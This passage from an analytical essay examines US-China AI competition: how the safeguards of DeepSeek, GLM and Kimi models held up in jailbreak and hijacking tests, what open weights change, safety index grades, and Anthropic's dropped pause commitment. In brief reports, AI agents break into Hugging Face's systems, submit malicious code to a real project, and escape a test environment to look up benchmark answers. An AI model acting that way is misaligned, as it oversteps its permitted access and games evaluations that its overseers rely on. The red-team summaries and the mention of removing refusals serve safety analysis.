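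With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than any of the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using the companies' services. It could do that with DeepSeek's models, which therefore had no filter, but not with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. Some of the gap between 94% and 8% in CAISI's figures may come from comparing unfiltered models with protected services. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss is also open-weight and TechRepublic gives a range of only 5–12% for the American models.

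The categories in DeepSeek's safety report cover crime, discrimination, harm to people and everyday ethics, but its description of them doesn't include a model acting against the people who run it, which is one of the dangers Amodei urged DeepSeek to take seriously. DeepSeek also ran at least some of the comparisons after releasing R1, since they include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out later.

### Newer Chinese models

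When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026, it published results only for capability and cost. It tested V4's safeguards that July, as part of CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The other models were Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and three recent versions of Claude Opus. GLM-5.2's results were mixed:

- **Hijacking.** None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. CAISI then had an automated system search for new ones, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the American ones.
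- **Hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

V4 therefore seems to have been easier to hijack than GLM-5.2 and more likely to answer sensitive questions about biology. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that V3.2-Speciale, a DeepSeek model tuned for reasoning, failed about 12% of its basic safety tests even without a jailbreak, while the Claude models failed almost none. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests.

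### What open weights change

DeepSeek's filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the version that gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbroken questions, unless they add their own filter. DeepSeek recommends that developers add one, but a criminal wouldn't.

People can also remove the refusals a lab has trained into a model. DeepSeek acknowledged in the Nature paper that further training could undo R1's protections, and CAISI mentions abliteration, which alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing. CAISI therefore treats its misuse results as a lower bound. But an honest user has no reason to remove a model's resistance to hijacking, so GLM-5.2's improvement there protects people who run the model themselves.

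A lab also can't recall an open model, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone. If Moonshot found a serious danger in Kimi K3, it could publish a safer version, but the old copies would still work. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a licence does little to stop someone already planning a crime.

Open weights have safety advantages too. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. Researchers can study how an open model works inside, and no company can secretly change it or cut off its users. This also limits any one company's power over the technology, though Amodei doubted that it limits power very much. He told ChinaTalk that a citizen of an autocracy gains little from having a model on a flash drive if the government has the biggest clusters of chips. He also called the question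 of open or closed weights mostly a red herring, because a model's strength matters far more. He considers a weak model harmless either way, and he wouldn't want China to get a very powerful one by theft or by public release.

DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI keeps building, so not all the dangers of open weights should be attributed to an American lab's exit. An exit might give them more customers, but they would also have one less model to learn from, so the next open model might be a little weaker.

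### Are Chinese labs becoming more careful?

Moonshot made the clearest effort with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

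Removing material from training is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing skill back has to find suitable data and retrain the model. But the removal had only a small effect on K3.1 Pro's score. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, and K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over that instead of the 57.2 it would have gained otherwise, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

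Chinese labs have also made safety promises. Z.ai signed the same international commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in Seoul in May 2024, and DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed a Chinese set that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their precautions, noted that Z.ai was working on a plan for existential risks.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of many chatbots and register them with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. These rules are largely about content, including political content, and they don't control what someone abroad does with a downloaded model. The safety rules for DeepSeek's filter forbid help with weapons and fraud, but also answers that glorify "counter-mainstream culture". A lab may therefore work hard to satisfy Chinese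 regulators and still pay little attention to bioweapons or loss of control.

American labs' record in 2026 makes the contrast less sharp. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by UK AISI, which had turned off some of the model's safeguards. In a milder incident, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

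### Who would the replacement be?

The best available comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from an American think tank. Its reviewers gave failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral), and concluded that poor safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The scores of five companies are:

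| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. They also reflect governance and openness, so a company that publishes little could get a lower score than the safety of its models warrants.

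If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would probably take over most of its work. Their average score is about 2.15, half a point below Anthropic's, while DeepSeek's is 2.2 points below Anthropic's. If Anthropic justified its work by comparing itself with DeepSeek, it would overstate the difference it makes by a factor of about four on this scale. That comparison would be more accurate if xAI took over most of the work. If xAI stopped, almost any replacement would be an improvement.

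Amodei gave ChinaTalk another reason to distinguish between American and Chinese replacements. One law can bind all the American companies, and a lab that sets a good example puts pressure on the others because regulators might go after them. He saw no such mechanism between the United States and China. But the pressure among American companies seems to have weakened. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

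If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, xAI's owner, SpaceX, would be one of the main replacements. Meta came fourth of the nine companies in the index, while xAI came seventh, behind Z.ai and Alibaba and ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. So the most careless of the likely leaders could well be American.

A Chinese company would become the main replacement only if all American labs stopped. That company might not be DeepSeek, and the tests of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's change to K3.1 Pro suggest that some of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals are more careful. Chinese labs' present behaviour also may not show how they would act in the lead. They have nearly always released models weaker than the best American ones, and a lab can reasonably think that its model adds little danger when stronger ones are already on sale. A Chinese lab in the lead could no longer reason this way, so it might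 test its models more thoroughly, or it might still release them for anyone to download, even if they were the most capable in the world.

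## How have American labs used Chinese competition to justify carrying on?

American labs have cited Chinese competition mostly when asking the government for policies such as export controls or lighter regulation. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, it pointed to competitors in general, and its closest competitors were American.

### After R1

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He thought that if China got enough chips to match American AI, it might pull ahead, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Without those chips, he thought, the United States and its allies might keep their lead for a long time, since AI can help build better AI.

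Amodei was arguing for export controls, not defending Anthropic's decision to build. Soon afterwards he told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. By that count, DeepSeek hardly affected Anthropic's decision, because if Anthropic had stopped, two to four other American companies would have carried on even without DeepSeek.

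Sam Altman responded to R1 by promising that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", or bring them forward. It is hard to tell how much R1 changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, 11 days after R1, but had planned since December to release it around then. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, probably in part because of competition from DeepSeek.

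OpenAI also cited DeepSeek in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, writing that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing. It asked the government to shield AI companies from state laws and protect their right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI was using Chinese competition to argue for lighter regulation, and whether it should be building the technology is a separate question.

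Anthropic limited its argument to chips. In December 2025 one of its executives, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that might let China close the gap.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first of its kind, and 11 other companies later adopted similar policies. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic couldn't get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level, it would pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

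Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception for competitors. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much easier to meet. Anthropic could use it if another developer was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards, though it would then also press the US government to act.

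Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards, including those that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It presents many of the stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

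Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (CP24, 2026). He didn't name China in the remarks that CP24 and Semafor quoted. That same month, Nathan Lambert estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, so Kaplan probably meant OpenAI and Google. CP24 also mentioned Anthropic's race with OpenAI to sell AI tools to businesses.

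Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has defended the change. Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well reach the next danger levels within two years, and the old policy would then have required the company to protect the models' parameters from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or imposing restrictions with a similar effect. The old policy also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was still below the next level, because admitting otherwise would have been so disruptive.

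Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab that stops when it first becomes worried will therefore often be unable to show outsiders why. Karnofsky expected others to think the company deluded, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but didn't want to commit Anthropic to one in advance.

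Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in its success. Some critics also reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding. One pointed out that a careful developer stops being careful if it speeds up to match a careless one. Another thought Anthropic was treating the lack of political will for a pause as unchangeable, when it could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

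Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception later, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last option. But they also thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic was obliged to push harder for regulation, since a rule binding every company would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. They feared that other companies would weaken their promises too. Several had done so by the summer, though possibly not because of Anthropic.

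The change puts protection against theft by the most capable governments among the recommendations for the industry, which fits badly with Anthropic's warnings about China. A Chinese lab that stole the best American model would catch up that day, however few chips it had for training. Karnofsky may well be right that a company can't build such protection while developing AI at full speed, but if so, a lab racing to stay ahead of China is also building models that China might steal.

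### A lead of 12 to 24 months

China was the main subject again in May 2026, when Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper describing two possible futures. In the first, the US government has tightened export controls and clamped down on smuggling and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the American lead at the time was "at least several months". It acknowledged that Chinese labs had excellent researchers, but said they had stayed close through distillation and American chips smuggled in or rented abroad.

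Anthropic also argued that a close race would make AI less safe, because labs would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would leave more room for caution. This is plausible, but a lead over China does not ease the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, which was probably the main pressure behind the February change. In the hopeful scenario, American labs keep releasing much stronger models, and democracies use the lead to set the rules for them.

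Jeffrey Ding criticized the assumptions of Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost everyone in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic was now talking about 2028. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that a military could put a new AI capability to use within weeks, noting that electricity took decades to change armies and that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

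Ding's point about dates has become weaker, since AI now does a growing share of the work of building new models. His point about adoption is better. If countries need years to make use of a new model, a few months' lead matters less than Anthropic suggests, whichever country has it. Ding also questioned whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cited a theoretical model of AI races in which additional competitors reduce safety when the teams' capability is low but improve it when their capability is high.

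### Can Chinese labs be both close and dependent?

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs are so close that America can't risk stopping, but also that they depend so heavily on American chips and models that better controls would leave them one or two years behind. These claims can both be true because today's gap reflects the American help Chinese labs are getting, while the one- or two-year gap is what Anthropic expects after they lose much of it.

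A short calculation shows how much slower they would have to become. Suppose that Chinese labs are seven months behind today and that tighter controls reduce their speed to a fraction s of the American speed. After two years,

lag = 7 + 24(1 − s)

The lag would reach 12 months if Chinese labs moved at about 79% of the American speed, and 24 months if they moved at about 29%. The lead Anthropic hopes for therefore depends on their speed falling within that range.

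If all American labs stopped and the tighter controls stayed in place, Chinese labs would be just as short of chips and would have no new American models to learn from, so they should go no faster than this. By the earlier delay formula, they would reach a target two years away at least 7 + 24(1/0.79 − 1) ≈ 13 months late. At the lower speed, they would be more than five years late.

If Anthropic is right about how much export controls could achieve, it can't also argue that a national halt would make little difference to when advanced AI arrives. Its case against a halt has to be that China would build advanced AI first. Amodei usually does put it that way, but someone who hears only that China is close behind could easily conclude that a halt would gain no time.

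If followers learn from leaders, American labs are partly responsible for how close the Chinese labs are. For example, a hypothetical Chinese lab might make eight months of progress a year on its own, but twelve by learning from American models. If it started seven months behind, it would still be seven months behind after three years, and the American labs would conclude that stopping would gain only seven months. But a third of the Chinese lab's progress, 12 months out of 36, would have come from learning from American models. Each new American model would help Chinese labs keep up, and its makers would later use their closeness to justify building the next one.

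Any one lab has a smaller effect, and stopping now wouldn't undo it. But a lab could avoid adding to it by stopping or by giving followers less to learn from. Anthropic has tried the second. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that the company restricts some uses of Claude partly so that foreign adversaries can't use it to optimise their own chips. The restriction makes sense only if Claude could help them a good deal.

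Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company sets an example of safe practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledged that this works best for the leading company, and only to some extent for others, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this undermined the case for trying to lead. Anthropic pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more safely, and he thought even its own safety standards were far too low to make that worthwhile.

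### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei changed his advice in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

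Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier lab, and Anthropic promised to allow this whatever other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, to limit the pace of progress, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with China. He said the United States could keep its lead under such coordination. But Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

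In November he was blunter, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't, but unlike the old policy, this promise doesn't specify a danger level that would trigger it.

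Whether the United States can slow down and stay ahead depends on how fast Chinese labs go in the meantime. Suppose that the most dangerous capabilities are two years away at the present American speed. A Chinese lab that is L months behind has 24 + L months of progress to make, and if the American labs take E extra months, they arrive after 24 + E. The Chinese lab arrives later as long as its speed, compared with the American speed today, is below

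(24 + L) ÷ (24 + E)

| Extra time the American labs take | Limit if Chinese labs are 7 months behind | Limit if they are 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 75% |
| 2 years | 65% | 56% |
| 5 years | 37% | 32% |

Amodei's lower figure of one extra year seems achievable. Chinese labs that are seven months behind would only have to become 14% slower, and even the shorter of the two leads in Anthropic's May paper is based on the controls slowing them by more than that. Gaining two extra years would require much more effective controls.

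Chinese labs might slow down if American labs did. The newsletter article *America First* raises the possibility that foreign labs' releases mostly follow from what American models have publicly shown. If so, American labs could slow the whole frontier and keep their lead by agreeing among themselves to slow down. The article calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models.

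People who think safety needs much more than two years draw a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would want American labs to resume, but only as fast as they had to. The last row of the table supports him on the need for a deal, because even very successful controls might not slow Chinese labs to a third of the present American speed.

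Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't, which could remove much of the advantage. If five American labs split their country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

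Safety rules differ in how much they would slow American labs, though critics of regulation often treat any rule as a gift to China. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in late 2025 that the rules then under discussion would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model, which is trivial given that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress supports his argument, since it implies that a lab that lost 1% of its research compute would reach a target two years away about three days late.

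Amodei's November proposals would use up more of the American lead. They include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, one such wait would use up most or all of a three-month lead, but less than half of an eight-month lead.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposed the September plan for the reason in his title. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but found Amodei's account of what a Chinese lead would mean "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei hadn't explained which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The extra time from a slowdown could easily be worth a Chinese lead of a few months if that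 lead would do limited harm, but even a small chance of a permanent and disastrous lead weighs heavily against slowing down alone.

### The same argument in China

Stan reported that Beijing took the September essay as further evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who thought Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to contain it. One pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. State media have obvious reasons to make this case, but Ding, an American academic, had also warned in May that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation.

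Anthropic, by contrast, believes safety talks will go best while the United States has a large lead. So far the controls haven't ruled out cooperation altogether, since the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Limiting how fast both countries build AI would be a much bigger concession for China, especially if it had to accept second place.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, gave his own reasons for carrying on in a blog post the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. Zhang (2026) translated parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would improve anyway and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms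 race".

Liu is probably right about his own effect, for the same reason that one American lab's exit would cause little delay. He also wanted DeepSeek in particular to succeed, because he thinks everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI and doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He cites the danger of an Anthropic lead as a reason to keep working at DeepSeek, much as Amodei cites the danger of a Chinese lead as a reason for American labs to keep building.
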